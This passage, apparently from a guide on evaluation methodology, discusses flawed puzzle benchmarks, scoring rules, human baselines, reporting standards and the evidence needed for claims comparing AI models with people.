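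The dispute also exposed a more basic fault, which was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, actors and their agents share a boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too. The puzzle can't be solved with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but Shojaee and colleagues originally included such cases. Their revised version stops at five pairs, and they point out that the models they tested already mostly failed at three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves.

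Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had far more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. So a puzzle's size can be a poor guide to its difficulty. An evaluator should use a program to confirm that every puzzle has a solution before running the test.

### Fixing the plan and describing the people

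Newer guidance on AI testing covers several of these steps. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks evaluators to state their assumptions about modality, pilot the test, calibrate baselines and report a plan before the main run. A pilot lets evaluators find out early that a font is too small or that people misread an instruction.

The plan should also include a rule for scoring unreadable answers. Shojaee and colleagues analysed only replies that followed the requested format, while Beger and colleagues counted badly formatted grids as wrong. Either rule can be reasonable, but an evaluator who chooses after seeing the scores can pick the one that favours humans or the one that favours AI. Publishing the scores under both rules removes most of the doubt about that choice.

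Human scores need as much description as model scores. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, asks for the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's. If there is no human baseline, it asks the developer to explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical and to offer another point of reference, such as expert judgement.

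Developers don't yet do this consistently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compares three reports from spring 2025 with the standard.

The 2025 comparison found that many details appeared in only some of the reports, and a few appeared in none. A report that compares formats should also describe the encoding, the editing tool, the practice puzzles and the time limit.

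### What each claim needs

Stronger claims need more evidence. A claim of human-level performance needs particular care, because failing to find a difference between two solvers doesn't show that they are equal. In the invented example, the measured lead is 5 points, but the true lead could be zero or 15. To claim equality, the evaluator should decide beforehand how large a shortfall would matter and then collect enough answers to rule it out. The evaluator also has to specify which people and which statistic the claim refers to, since a typical person and the best of ten can score very differently.

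| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| The model beats people on these puzzles in this format | Scores for both on the same puzzles in that format, with a full account of time limits, tools and practice |
| Format affects people and the model differently | Scores for both in at least two encodings that convert without loss, with a confidence interval for the interaction |
| The model is better at reasoning in general | A lead across several encodings and several kinds of problem, with control tasks to show that reading and writing don't explain it |
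| The model lacks a reasoning ability | Failure on solvable problems in every reasonable encoding and response format, despite good results on the control tasks |
| The model can handle novelty | Success on newly written problems in familiar and unfamiliar symbols, with decoding controls and human scores to check the difficulty |
| The model performs at human level | A named group of people and a named statistic, comparable test conditions, and an interval that rules out a meaningful shortfall in each encoding the claim covers |
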